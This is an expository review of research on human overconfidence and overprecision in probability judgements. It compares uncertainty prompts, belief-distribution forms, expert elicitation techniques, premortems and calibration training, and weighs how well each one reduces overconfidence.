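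Seeing events as more knowable was associated with worse Brier scores on hard questions, where people are usually overconfident, and with better scores on easy questions, where they are often underconfident. If an uncertainty prompt makes questions seem more knowable, it should therefore do the most harm on hard questions.

### Two possible effects of a prompt

A prompt may reveal ignorance, which should usually moderate a probability, as when Walters and colleagues asked people to list missing information. It may also present the question as knowable, which could make the probability more extreme. Tannenbaum and colleagues discuss an extension of their model that keeps these two effects apart. For a question with two options, it is:

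odds of A against B = (strength of A ÷ strength of B)^(λ × k′)

Here λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight a person gives to the evidence rather than to even odds. This weight should fall when she feels more ignorant. The other number, k′, should rise when the question seems more knowable.

Suppose A seems twice as strong as B to someone, λ is 0.8 and k′ is 2. She then gives A a probability of 75%. If a prompt makes her feel more ignorant and lowers λ to 0.6, the probability falls to 70%. But if the same prompt also raises k′ to 2.67, the probability returns to 75%, and a larger rise would leave her surer than before.

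The claim that an uncertainty prompt has this second effect is an inference. Tannenbaum and colleagues reworded questions and gave people a guessing game, but they did not ask anyone to reflect on what they didn't know before giving a probability. Soll and colleagues asked people to rate their knowledge, but their manuscript does not report whether this made commuting times or incomes seem more knowable.

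In the "consider the unknowns" experiments, asking for "missing information" implied that the question had a knowable answer, yet people's probabilities fell. This limits how large the second effect could have been in those experiments. But most of the questions were about facts, which people already see as highly knowable. A prompt could do more to change how people see a forecast, or any other question that mixes knowledge with chance.

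The wording of a prompt may also matter. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) argues that people intuitively distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. In everyday language, people tend to say they are "sure" or "confident" about knowable facts, and to speak of "chance" and "likelihood" when they have randomness in mind. A prompt that asks "how confident are you?" therefore uses the language people tend to use for knowable facts.

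Any backfire would probably be greatest among people who feel well informed. In two studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues found signs that knowability ratings had more influence on k when people rated their own knowledge highly. The result was significant only when they combined the studies (p = .035), and they call it tentative. Such an effect would fit Soll and colleagues' finding that people who were sure of their choice gave probabilities that were too high. But the same pattern would appear if people averaged two feelings of uncertainty, without any change in how they saw the question.

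It may also be hard to design a prompt that has only one of the two effects. In a research poster, Lob (2024) reports that people's perceptions of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty are not independent. A prompt that makes people more aware of their ignorance may therefore also change how random the event seems to them.

### Thinking about a class of similar cases

If people are more moderate when they think about chance, a prompt could ask them how often similar things happen instead of how much they know. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Soll and colleagues illustrate the difference with Mozart's year of birth. People normally ask themselves what they know about Mozart, but they could treat him as a random draw from all classical composers and think about when such composers were born.

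Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend drawing attention to chance where people tend to be overconfident. They suspect that considering the opposite also works by drawing attention to chance, because imagining a different outcome makes the actual one seem less predictable, but they did not test this. They cite a 1991 review by Keren, which found that the earlier studies reporting good calibration had used tasks with many interchangeable events. Such tasks may also give people more practice and feedback, so the review doesn't show that people were well calibrated because they thought of each event as one of a class.

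A class of similar cases makes an event feel random and also provides a base rate. Mentioning other games between the Bulls and the Pistons pulled fans' estimates towards 50%. But if 190 of 200 similar businesses failed within three years, someone who had given a new business a 60% chance of failing should move towards 95%. Taking an outside view can therefore justify more confidence as well as less.

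Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that training in this approach helps, although the training also covered other things. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events. The training encouraged forecasters to consider how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances. It also told them to average several opinions, use statistical models where appropriate, and watch for biases such as overconfidence and excessive caution.

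An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, but the absolute change was small because forecasters overall were only about 3 points overconfident. Trained forecasters who also worked in teams were overconfident by about 1 point. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of the same series of tournaments. Neither result shows how much the outside view contributed, and Chang and colleagues call for future work on which parts of the training were most effective. An explicit warning about overconfidence could have produced some of the improvement in calibration by itself.

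Soll and colleagues' experiments also show that thinking about a class isn't enough when people know little about it. Their participants were already judging a random worker, household or day, and were still overprecise. Looking up the real distribution for the city would have solved this problem, but reliable figures are not always available. Soll and colleagues give the example of a doctor who finds conflicting complication rates for an operation in the medical literature. She can start from those rates, but she still has to allow for not knowing which is right.

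## Assigning a probability to every possible outcome

Someone estimating a number may never think about values far from her best guess. One remedy is to show her every possible value, divided into ranges, and ask how likely each range is to contain the true value. Haran and colleagues found that intervals calculated from such answers were wider, and contained the true value more often, than intervals people gave directly. But Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, found that answering these questions usually made people more confident in their best guess. Both results can be right because the first is about intervals and the second is about confidence in a single guess.

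### From probabilities to an interval

In Haran and colleagues' first experiment, people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh one month ahead. They saw nine ranges, from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above", and gave each a probability. The website didn't let them continue until the probabilities added up to 100%. The result is a belief distribution, a set of probabilities, adding to 100%, that a person spreads over all possible outcomes. (Soll and colleagues used similar questions to measure how concentrated people's beliefs were.)

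Haran and colleagues then calculated a 90% interval from each person's answers. Suppose someone gives these probabilities, and 0% to everything else:

| Temperature | Probability |
|---|---|
| 40–49°F | 5% |
| 50–59°F | 20% |
| 60–69°F | 40% |
| 70–79°F | 25% |
| 80–89°F | 10% |

The calculation starts with the most likely range, 60–69°F, which has a 40% probability. It adds the more likely of the two neighbouring ranges, 70–79°F, to reach 65%, and then 50–59°F to reach 85%. Adding all of 80–89°F would take the total to 95%, so the calculation adds only half of that range. The 90% interval therefore runs from 50°F to about 85°F. Haran and colleagues chose this procedure because it uses as few ranges as possible, which makes wide intervals harder to produce.

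They expected an improvement for several reasons. People have to consider extreme values, even if they then assign those values a probability of zero. People also make many small judgements instead of one large one, and they can't overstate every probability at once because the total must be 100%.

Earlier research had also found that people are less overconfident when they judge an interval than when they produce one. For example, when asked how likely someone else's 90% interval is to contain the truth, people give a probability below 90%.

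### Hit rates and widths

The table shows the results of Haran and colleagues' three experiments. In each cell, the first figure is for intervals people gave directly and the second is for intervals calculated from belief distributions.

| Experiment | Hit rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature in Pittsburgh | 73.8% → 88.3% | 23.6 → 31.8 degrees |
| 2. Temperature in Washington, DC | 29.2% → 73.9% | not compared |
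| 3. Years when presidents were first elected | 54.3% → 76.9% | 18.2 → 36.3 years |

The calculated intervals did better in all three experiments. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so the improvement came from expressing more uncertainty. But the hit rate came close to 90% only in Experiment 1. In the other two, people were still overprecise by 13 to 16 percentage points.

The 103 participants in Experiment 1 also gave the two ends of an interval as separate answers, each with 95% confidence. These intervals were as wide on average as the calculated ones (33.2 degrees), but their hit rate was only 73.8%. The average width is misleading because eight people gave ends below 30°F or above 119°F, and a few huge intervals can raise the average without adding many hits.

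Experiment 2 produced the largest difference, but its hit rates are a poor guide to how well either method works in general. Each of the 116 participants made one forecast in one format. The reported figures imply that only 24 gave an interval directly, and 7 of those were right. The temperatures all fell between 31°F and 40°F, so everyone was answering almost the same question. The comparison between formats is more reliable because both groups were forecasting the same weather.

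The researchers also varied the form in Experiment 2. The main scale covered either 100 or 200 degrees, divided into either 10 or 20 ranges. All four versions had a higher hit rate than direct intervals, and the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. But the width of a calculated interval depended on the researchers' choice of ranges as well as the person's uncertainty. People who saw 20 ranges gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, and people who saw 10 gave some to 4.2. If the number of ranges had not affected the beliefs people reported, the first group should have used about twice as many ranges as the second.

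Experiment 3 had a similar problem. The 334 participants estimated when sixteen twentieth-century presidents were first elected, giving direct intervals for eight and belief distributions for the other eight. The distribution form divided the century into decades, so someone who remembered that John F. Kennedy won in 1960 could put 100% on the 1960s but could not report the exact year. Her calculated interval would still be nine or ten years wide. Some of the extra width in this experiment may therefore have come from the decade categories rather than from participants' uncertainty.

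### Do later estimates improve?

Haran and colleagues' best evidence that the method changes how people think is an order effect in Experiment 3. Half of the participants gave belief distributions before direct intervals, and the other half did the reverse. Direct intervals averaged 20.8 years among people who had already given belief distributions and 15.6 years among those who had not (p = .001). Both groups gave these intervals in the same format, so the decades on the form can't directly explain the difference. Practice alone probably can't either, because intervals did not widen over each set of eight.

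Earlier methods had not had this effect. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) showed people a series of intervals, adjusting the width until people were as confident as the researchers wanted. Overprecision fell, but it returned when people went back to giving ordinary intervals.

The later intervals in Haran and colleagues' experiment were still much narrower than the calculated ones, and the researchers don't report how much more often the later intervals contained the true answer. People may also have got used to thinking in decades and started giving rounder, wider intervals.

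*Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran's doctoral dissertation, reports three more experiments on the effect. People saw 100 numbers for two seconds, then gave a range they thought contained exactly 90 of them. Because the researchers knew all the numbers, they could check each range separately instead of counting how many ranges out of ten were right.

In the first of these experiments, 155 people each gave one such range and one belief distribution. The ranges contained more of the numbers when people had given the belief distribution first, even when the two tasks used different sets of numbers with different limits (p = .03). This suggests that people weren't only drawing on numbers they had just recalled.

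The other two experiments suggest that this benefit depends on quite specific conditions. It appeared when the practice numbers were mostly bunched in the middle of the scale, but not when they were spread almost evenly. It also appeared when people saw the practice numbers for two seconds, but not for half a second or eight seconds. Haran proposes that people start to doubt themselves when they have to judge ranges for which they recall few numbers. This wouldn't happen if they barely saw the numbers, because they would have no firm impression to doubt, or if they saw the numbers clearly enough to have no reason for doubt.

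This explanation fits the results, but it rests on small experiments with an unusual task, in which participants looked briefly at a set of numbers and then described how widely the numbers varied. People can get better at this without learning to allow for the chance that their answer to a factual question is wrong.

Hu and Simmons ran what they describe as a cleaner test of the effect on later estimates and could not reproduce it. Their test was not an exact replication because they asked about other people's preferences instead of presidents. Under Haran's account, the effect may also be absent in some conditions. Even so, a belief distribution cannot be counted on to improve a person's later intervals.

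### Neglecting the ways one could be wrong

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, Moore (2022) proposes that people are overprecise because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. It is hard to consider them all when there are many. Someone forecasting a football team's score, for instance, could be wrong about the weather, the opponent's defence or an injury. If people are too sure because they overlook other possibilities, a form that lists every possible score should reduce overprecision.

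Little, Moore and colleagues develop a related idea mathematically in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*. In their model, people correctly allow for the uncertainty that remains if their assumptions are true, but don't fully allow for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. They are therefore too precise, like the forecaster who treated her best guess of a city's average temperature as the true average.

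This version of the theory also suggests why listing outcomes might not be enough. A fan who assumes that it won't snow can give the range "6 points or fewer" a 1% chance, because that outcome really is unlikely in dry weather. The form has made her consider the outcome but not the assumption that makes it look unlikely. In contrast, someone answering the "consider the unknowns" prompt might write down that she doesn't know the weather forecast.

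### Could the wider intervals be an artefact?

Hu and Simmons suspected that the form itself was widening the intervals. Someone who sees a row of empty boxes may feel she should put a little probability in each, even if she thinks some outcomes are impossible. The interval calculated from her answers will then be wider than her beliefs warrant.

Assigning small probabilities to unlikely outcomes can make the calculated interval much wider. Suppose someone thinks the temperature has a 20% chance of being in the 50s, a 50% chance of being in the 60s and a 30% chance of being in the 70s. Her calculated 90% interval is 25 degrees wide. If she gives 2% to each of the six other ranges on the Pittsburgh form and reduces the first three in proportion, the interval grows to 40 degrees, even though she may be just as sure as before that the temperature will be between 50°F and 79°F.

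Hu and Simmons found some evidence of this in two of their studies, though they designed neither study to test it. Some participants first ticked every range that could possibly contain the answer, then gave a belief distribution. Of these participants, 61.9% in one study and 65.0% in the other gave some probability to a range they hadn't ticked.

On average, people became surer of their original guess. This is evidence against a more charitable explanation, that they had ticked only the ranges they thought were reasonably likely and realised when they saw the form again that other outcomes were possible too. Haran and colleagues hoped for that realisation, but it should have made people less sure of their original guess.

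The same suspicion applies to other research that uses these forms. For example, the distributions in *Wide of the mark* could be flat partly because people put a little probability on every outcome. This can't fully explain the results for every task, though, since Soll and colleagues found distributions slightly more concentrated than reality.

### Asking everyone the same question

Hu and Simmons tested whether giving a belief distribution makes people less sure. They asked everyone for a best guess and randomly assigned some participants to give a distribution as well. Both groups rated their confidence in their guess from 1 to 9 and gave the probability that it was right or close to right. In one study, they could also bet on their guess.

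Hu and Simmons expected the method to work. They ran ten studies and preregistered them all, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The 511 people in Study 1 predicted the winners of American football games. Those who gave a belief distribution were about as confident as those who gave a 90% interval. Study 1 was the only one of the ten without a group that did neither.

The table shows how much higher confidence was among people who gave a belief distribution than among people who gave only a best guess. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

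| Study | What people predicted | Confidence rating (1 to 9) | Probability of being right (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football scores | +0.58* | +4.3* |
| 3, guess before distribution | Others' preferences | +0.34* | +4.2* |
| 3, guess after distribution | Others' preferences | +0.23* | +4.6* |
| 4 | Others' preferences | +0.04 | −1.0 |
| 5 | Others' preferences | +0.33* | +4.0* |
| 6 | Football scores | +0.54* | +1.7 |
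| 7 | Others' preferences | +0.25 | +2.8 |
| 8 | Others' preferences | +0.26* | +2.3 |
| 9 | Basketball scores | +0.44* | +5.4* |
| 10 | Basketball scores | +0.48* | +5.2* |

Giving a belief distribution never significantly lowered confidence on either measure, and usually raised it. The increases were small compared with the overconfidence people already had. In Study 2, participants gave an average probability of 60.5% that their prediction was within five points of the team's score, but only 37.7% of their predictions were that close. Participants were overconfident on average in every condition of every study, so greater confidence made their overconfidence worse. Giving a distribution also didn't make them better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones.

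The bets in Study 2 provide weaker evidence. Participants received a 20-cent bonus and could keep it or risk it for 40 cents. Those who had given a belief distribution were 7 percentage points more likely to bet than those who had given only a best guess, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .117). With so little money at stake, many people may have made the choice for fun.

In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, Hu and Simmons found that intervals calculated from belief distributions were wider than the intervals other people gave directly. This reproduced Haran and colleagues' result, but with other measures they found no sign that people had become less sure.

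The effect may also fade with repetition. It was largest for each person's first prediction and shrank over the next few. Hu and Simmons don't know whether people got used to the form or stopped paying attention.

### Considering other outcomes without giving probabilities

Hu and Simmons next looked for a version that would lower confidence. In Studies 6 and 7, some people gave their best, second-best and third-best guesses, which seems like an easy way to remind them that their first guess could be wrong. Doing so raised confidence in the first guess by 0.30 points in Study 6 and 0.31 points in Study 7 on the nine-point scale. Stated probabilities were almost unchanged in Study 6 and rose by 4.0 points in Study 7.

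In Study 8, some participants rated how surprised they would be if the answer fell in each range, which made no significant difference. Others only ticked the ranges that might contain the answer. Their confidence ratings were 0.23 points lower than those of people who did nothing extra, but this difference was barely significant (p = .047), and the 1.8-point fall in stated probability was not significant. In Studies 9 and 10, ticking ranges had no significant effect on either measure, and all four estimates were slightly positive, so the result in Study 8 may well have been chance.

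People who ticked the possible ranges and then gave a belief distribution became more confident, much like those who gave only a distribution. Their stated probabilities were 5.3 percentage points higher than normal in Study 9 and 4.7 points higher in Study 10. Hu and Simmons conclude that assigning probabilities to the outcomes raises confidence, but considering the outcomes does not.

The results for multiple guesses don't fully fit this conclusion, because participants who made them also became more confident without assigning any probabilities. Ranking three guesses may remind people how much they prefer the first, much as assigning probabilities shows them that they gave it the most. Hu and Simmons did not test this explanation.

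### Why might it make people surer?

Hu and Simmons think assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe. Most participants put more than half of their probability on the three ranges closest to their guess, and many put at least three-quarters there. For example, one person guessed that 25% of respondents would choose a certain option, then put most of the probability between 21% and 40%. Someone like this may feel she was right all along after seeing how little probability she gave to the other ranges.

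People who gave more probability to the ranges near their guess were also more confident. This fits the explanation, but people who were already confident would also have given those ranges more probability. In two exploratory follow-up studies, Hu and Simmons asked people to rate their confidence before and after assigning the probabilities. Most people's ratings did not change. Most of those who became more confident said that their prediction now seemed more likely or that the other outcomes seemed implausible. Many of those who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they hadn't considered. Moore's theory may therefore be right about some people, even though the average effect goes the other way.

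Windschitl and Chambers found in 2004 that people thought an outcome was more likely, and bet more on it, when they saw it beside implausible ones. They did not find this effect when people gave numerical probabilities, so it can't easily explain why numerical probabilities rose in Hu and Simmons's studies.

A simpler explanation is that people may have calculated their answers from their distributions. Suppose a fan predicts that a team will score 24 points. She gives 15% to 13–18 points, 45% to 19–24, 25% to 25–30, and 3% to each of the five other ranges on the form. If the researchers then ask how likely the score is to be within five points of her prediction, she can add the 45% to most of the 25% and get about 66%. Without the form, she might have relied on intuition and said 60%. She would then have given a higher answer without feeling more confident, but this wouldn't explain why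 the confidence ratings also rose.

This example also shows that a wide interval doesn't rule out too much confidence in a guess. The fan's calculated 90% interval runs from about 8 to 35 points, which looks cautious. But the 66% probability she gives to scores within five points of her guess is much too high if she is only as accurate as the participants in Study 2, who came that close 37.7% of the time. The width of the 90% interval shows that she gives plenty of probability to extreme scores, but not how much she gives to scores near her guess.

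### Do intervals or ratings measure certainty better?

Hu and Simmons argue that interval widths are a poor measure of confidence. In Study 2, willingness to bet correlated positively with confidence ratings and stated probabilities (r = 0.28 for each), but it was almost unrelated to the width of the intervals people gave directly (r = −0.05) and only weakly related to the width of the calculated intervals (r = −0.11).

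But this test favours ratings and probabilities. Like the bet, they were about whether the score would be within five points of the guess, while the intervals were not tied to that margin. Participants also decided whether to bet soon after giving their ratings and probabilities, so some may have just wanted to be consistent. And a correlation of 0.28 is not high for answers that should all express the same belief.

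Neither Haran nor Moore seems to have published a direct reply. Moore had seen the research, since Hu and Simmons thank him for feedback, but the Center for Open Science's *Q&A with Researcher Don Moore* (2025) mentions no reply among his current projects. His later research does address measurement. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) still used belief distributions, citing evidence that they give better-calibrated judgements than intervals do, but also found that different measures of certainty hardly agree.

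Li and colleagues asked 242 people to guess how many blurry pictures they had identified correctly. Participants expressed their certainty through a rating, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90% interval and a belief distribution. The average correlation between these measures was 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated people who had coherent beliefs and reported them with a similar amount of random error. Li and colleagues conclude that most people don't have a clear probability distribution in mind and put together an answer to each question from a vague sense of how sure they are, so small changes in wording can change their answers.

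In a second study, 163 basketball fans predicted the margin of victory in a championship game. Ratings, stated probabilities and bets were fairly consistently correlated, but the width of people's intervals was unrelated to how much they bet (r = −0.03). This supports Hu and Simmons's doubts about using intervals to measure how sure someone feels.

The format can also change what researchers conclude. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that older people were more certain than younger people when they answered with probabilities, but not when they gave intervals.

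Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, are more optimistic. They agree that individual measures of overconfidence tend to correlate only modestly, but find that the measures share a reliable common core that is stable over time. Combining several measures may therefore reveal which people tend to be overconfident. But a single measure may not be enough to show whether a prompt has worked, because the prompt may affect how people use that particular scale.

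### Which measure to use

For someone who needs a range to plan with, such as a shop manager ordering stock, the best measure of a method is how often its ranges have contained the true value and how wide they were. Whether filling in the form made the forecaster feel surer matters less. Haran and colleagues' method does well by this standard, and the manager can calculate a 50% or 80% interval from the same answers.

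Extra width can make an interval more accurate if it happens to offset people's overprecision, even when it doesn't reflect what they believe. But the amount of extra width depends partly on how the researchers divided the scale. The manager would have to compare past intervals with what happened before trusting a "90%" interval to be right 90% of the time. She should also check the probabilities near the best guess, because people can be too confident there even when their whole intervals have a high hit rate.

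To find out whether a prompt has made people less sure, researchers should ask everyone the same question about the same guess. A stated probability is better than a rating because researchers can compare it with how often people were right. In Studies 6 and 8, belief distributions significantly raised ratings but not stated probabilities, so the ratings alone would have made the evidence of greater overconfidence look stronger. Bets are useful for predicting what people will do, provided the stakes are large enough to matter to them. Hu and Simmons's results on these measures are better evidence than the earlier interval widths, and they give no reason to expect that assigning a probability to every outcome will make people doubt their best guess.

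We can't learn much from this about estimating the probability of a single event. Haran and colleagues tested only estimates of quantities, and suggested that future research look at events such as an earthquake damaging a building. Such an event has only two possible outcomes, so there is no range of values to divide up. Once someone has given damage a probability of 2%, the only entry left on the form is 98% for no damage.

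## Prompts used with experts who give probability distributions

Risk analysts often need numbers for quantities that nobody has measured, so they interview experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual procedure. An analyst picks a panel, often of six to twelve people, words each question so that it has only one meaning, and records a probability distribution from each expert. In a Dutch study of Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, twelve experts gave distributions for quantities involved in chicken processing. The researchers used these to calculate the inputs for a model of how much of the bacterium reaches the public.

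If the experts' distributions are too narrow, the model will make the risk look better understood than it is. Knol and colleagues suggest asking experts for a reason their answer might be wrong, or asking them to think about extremely high and low values before they give a central one. They did not test this advice. Other researchers have tested similar prompts, but mostly on students.

### Three techniques for widening a range

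*Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) tested three techniques that analysts commonly use. The 110 participants were undergraduates in Turin who had taken a statistics course, not experts. They answered five questions about the environment, such as how far sea levels will rise in the next century, and five general ones, such as the area of Italy. The student with the best score would win 100 euros.

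An analyst normally names a probability and asks for a value, as Alpert and Raiffa did when they asked for fractiles. With the fixed-value technique, the analyst instead names a value and asks how likely the truth is to be below it, much as Haran and colleagues asked for the probability of ready-made intervals. This changes the form of the question but doesn't ask people to reflect on their ignorance. Two earlier experiments found that the technique improved calibration.

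All the students first gave a lowest and a highest value, and had to be "absolutely sure" that the true value lay between them. Some then gave values for fixed probabilities. The others gave the probabilities that the true value was below points 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along their own range. For example, a student who was sure that Italy covers between 200,000 and 400,000 square kilometres would give the probabilities that it covers less than 220,000, less than 300,000 and less than 380,000.

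The researchers then asked some students whether they could think of an explanation for the truth being below their lowest value, and then for it being above their highest. Students who could think of one had to move that end of the range outwards. This prompt has people reflect by looking for scenarios that their range had ruled out.

The other students considered hypothetical bets. They imagined paying 100 euros if the truth was below their lowest value and receiving 1 euro if it wasn't, and then a similar bet on their highest value. Anyone who refused a bet had to widen the range. The reflection lies in deciding whether to accept. If p is the probability that the truth is below the lowest value, the average gain in euros is:

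(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

This is positive if p is less than about 1%, so someone who is absolutely sure should accept. A refusal may reveal a doubt that the student left out of her range, or it may just mean that she doesn't like risking 100 euros to win one.

### Most students left their ranges alone

Students changed one or both ends of the range in only 262 of 824 cases, or about a third. They did so significantly more often when asked for scenarios than when offered bets. But the true value was still outside their 90% ranges about half the time, and the researchers found no overall effect on hit rates. The fixed-value questions led to slightly fewer misses than the usual questions (p = .07), and the scenarios to slightly fewer than the bets, but neither difference was statistically significant. Ferretti and colleagues did not report how much wider the ranges became.

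The students' real hit rate was probably below 50%. The researchers excluded 107 answers as not credible because the student's lowest value was more than three times the truth or the highest was less than a third of it. All of these ranges missed the truth, so including them would raise the share of misses from about 50% to about 56%.

The procedure may have limited the benefit. A student who couldn't think of an explanation, or said she couldn't, had nothing more to do at that step. A student who lowered her lowest value may still not have widened her 90% range by much. That range starts at the value with a 5% chance of being too high, which is halfway between her lowest value and her 10% value if the probability is spread evenly between them. If she lowered the lowest value by 50 and changed nothing else, her 90% range would start only 25 lower.

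Ferretti and colleagues think the fixed-value questions worked less well than hoped because the students had set the ends of the range themselves and usually put them too close together. An analyst could supply the ends instead, but experts might then take them as information about the answer.

The researchers also asked the students which side of their middle estimate they would rather bet on, and told those with a preference to move the estimate toward that side. This tests whether the middle estimate is in the right place, but not whether the range is wide enough.

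| Type of question | Preferred one side | Moved towards the truth | Moved away from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 180 of 433 (42%) | 106 of 180 (59%) | 57 of 180 (32%) |
| Fixed value | 215 of 391 (55%) | 95 of 215 (44%) | 96 of 215 (45%) |

The bet often revealed that students did not fully believe their own middle estimates. It improved those estimates more often than it worsened them on fixed-probability questions, but not on fixed-value questions.

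*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022), a later journal article that Ferretti also co-wrote, reports two experiments with general-knowledge questions. It tests the same scenarios and bets as the 2016 experiment, which the team had described as the first in a series. The two papers may therefore share data, so it is safer to count them as one project than as independent confirmation.

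The article similarly concludes that scenarios and bets were "not very effective". Automatic stretching worked better. The researchers multiplied the width of each person's range and then asked for a new distribution over the wider range. People did not have to recognise that their first range was too narrow, which most of the students in Turin had failed to do. But a multiplier also stretches ranges that were already wide enough, and people may put some probability on the added values only because the form includes them, as with belief distributions.

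### Business owners forecasting their own sales

Results from students guessing the area of Italy may not apply to people who know their subject. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) studied the owners of 6,594 American firms, most of them very small, who forecast their own sales over the next three months. The researchers checked the forecasts against records from the company that processed the firms' payments, and paid owners up to $400 for forecasts within 10% of actual sales.

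In the later rounds of the survey, owners also gave three or five possible sales figures, from lowest to highest, with probabilities adding up to 100%. Actual sales fell outside this range 39.4% of the time. Some owners may have used "lowest" to mean a typical bad quarter rather than the worst possible one, in which case this figure would overstate their overprecision. But their distributions were also too narrow by another measure, with only about half the variance they should have had.

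In two rounds, Bloom and colleagues randomly chose about half of the owners to consider different scenarios before forecasting. The idea came from research on very good forecasters, who tend to think about best and worst cases first. The prompt had no measurable effect on overprecision or on how often owners won the accuracy reward. With 2,480 responses across the two rounds, the researchers would probably have detected a change of about 6 percentage points in the share of sales that fell outside the owners' range, but not a change of 2 or 3 points.

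This is strong evidence against a short scenario prompt, because the owners knew their businesses and had money at stake. But the survey was designed to take only about ten minutes. Knol and colleagues prefer face-to-face interviews because they allow more explanation and may make experts feel more responsible for their answers. An interviewer can also ask a follow-up question when an expert says that nothing could go wrong. Neither the Turin experiment nor the survey tested follow-up questions of this kind.

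Showing owners a dashboard of their recent revenue reduced overprecision. It also raised the share who won the reward by about 2 percentage points, from a low base (18% of all forecasts won). The benefit had disappeared by later rounds. Looking up past sales showed the owners how much their sales varied, and they could use this information without first noticing that they were too sure.

### Premortems

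In the version of the premortem that psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team's leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, then the team shares them and improves the plan. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) recommends a similar exercise for estimates, in which experts give a judgement, imagine it turned out to be wrong, and explain how that could have happened.

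This prompt is close to "consider the alternative", but it presents the failure as a fact instead of a possibility. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, Klein's original article relied on a 1989 experiment in which people thought of about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. The experimenters did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good.

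In controlled experiments, premortems fairly consistently lower people's confidence in a plan. The same review describes a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students received a university's plan for dealing with a security breach by requiring everyone to change their email passwords within five days. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task.

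In the largest set of studies, *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) asked 2,345 people to predict basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solve anagrams. Participants who did a premortem were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. They also tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. This is a serious drawback for someone trying to meet a goal, but less of one for an expert estimating a risk, who may have overlooked those outside factors.

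None of these findings shows that the lower confidence was more accurate. The flu and password plans were hypothetical, so there was no outcome to compare with the students' confidence. Basketball and football games do have results, but Gandhi and colleagues reported only how confidence, explanations and behaviour changed, not whether confidence became more accurate. Keysor and colleagues left forecasts to future research.

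Some studies measured other benefits of premortems. The online review describes an experiment with 101 programme managers and engineers who looked for risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare problems that had occurred in the historical case behind the exercise. In *Improving Planning*, a thesis by Peabody (2017), teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they had done a premortem. These results suggest that premortems can improve plans, but a team may find more risks and still misjudge how likely they are.

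The timing of the estimate also matters. After the students in the flu study had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This is reasonable if the solutions make the plan more likely to succeed. An analyst who wants the probability that the final plan will fail should therefore ask for it after the team has made its changes, and can't assume that the caution from the premortem will last.

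### A training course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, whose work involves giving probabilities, before and after a three- to four-hour commercial online course. Each time, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger and gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities.

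The course combined several of the techniques above. For intervals, it told analysts to start with extremely wide ranges. It then had them choose between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and spinning a wheel with a stated chance of winning the same amount. An analyst who would rather spin a wheel with a 95% chance of winning than bet that the true value is above her lower limit isn't 95% sure of that limit, so she should move it down until she has no preference. She would test her upper limit the same way, then do a premortem by assuming that her answer was wrong and explaining why. The course also included six practice tests, with feedback after each.

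The reported averages and test statistics imply that the hit rate of the analysts' intervals rose from roughly 40% to roughly 75%, still short of 90%. This is a much larger change than Ferretti and colleagues found, but the course lasted several hours and included direct instructions to give wide ranges.

Calibration on the true-or-false questions got worse. On the same kind of calculation, the analysts were underconfident by about 10 percentage points before the course and about 14 points afterwards. Their stated probabilities fell by about 8 points, but underconfidence rose by less because their accuracy also fell slightly. The analysts whose intervals improved most were not the ones who improved most on true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people generally less confident without making them better at judging how much they knew.

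If they are right, such a course could do harm in intelligence work, because earlier research they cite found that analysts' real forecasts were underconfident, particularly when the analysts were likely to be held accountable for mistakes.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a second test. It also can't separate the effects of the bets, the premortem, the feedback and the advice to start wide. The participants were professional analysts, but they answered questions about city populations, not their own work.

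### Feedback on past estimates

In principle, feedback has an advantage over a prompt because it can show people whether they are too sure or not sure enough. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who quickly learn how their judgements turned out, are very well calibrated. They also make the same kind of judgement repeatedly, which may help as much as the feedback.

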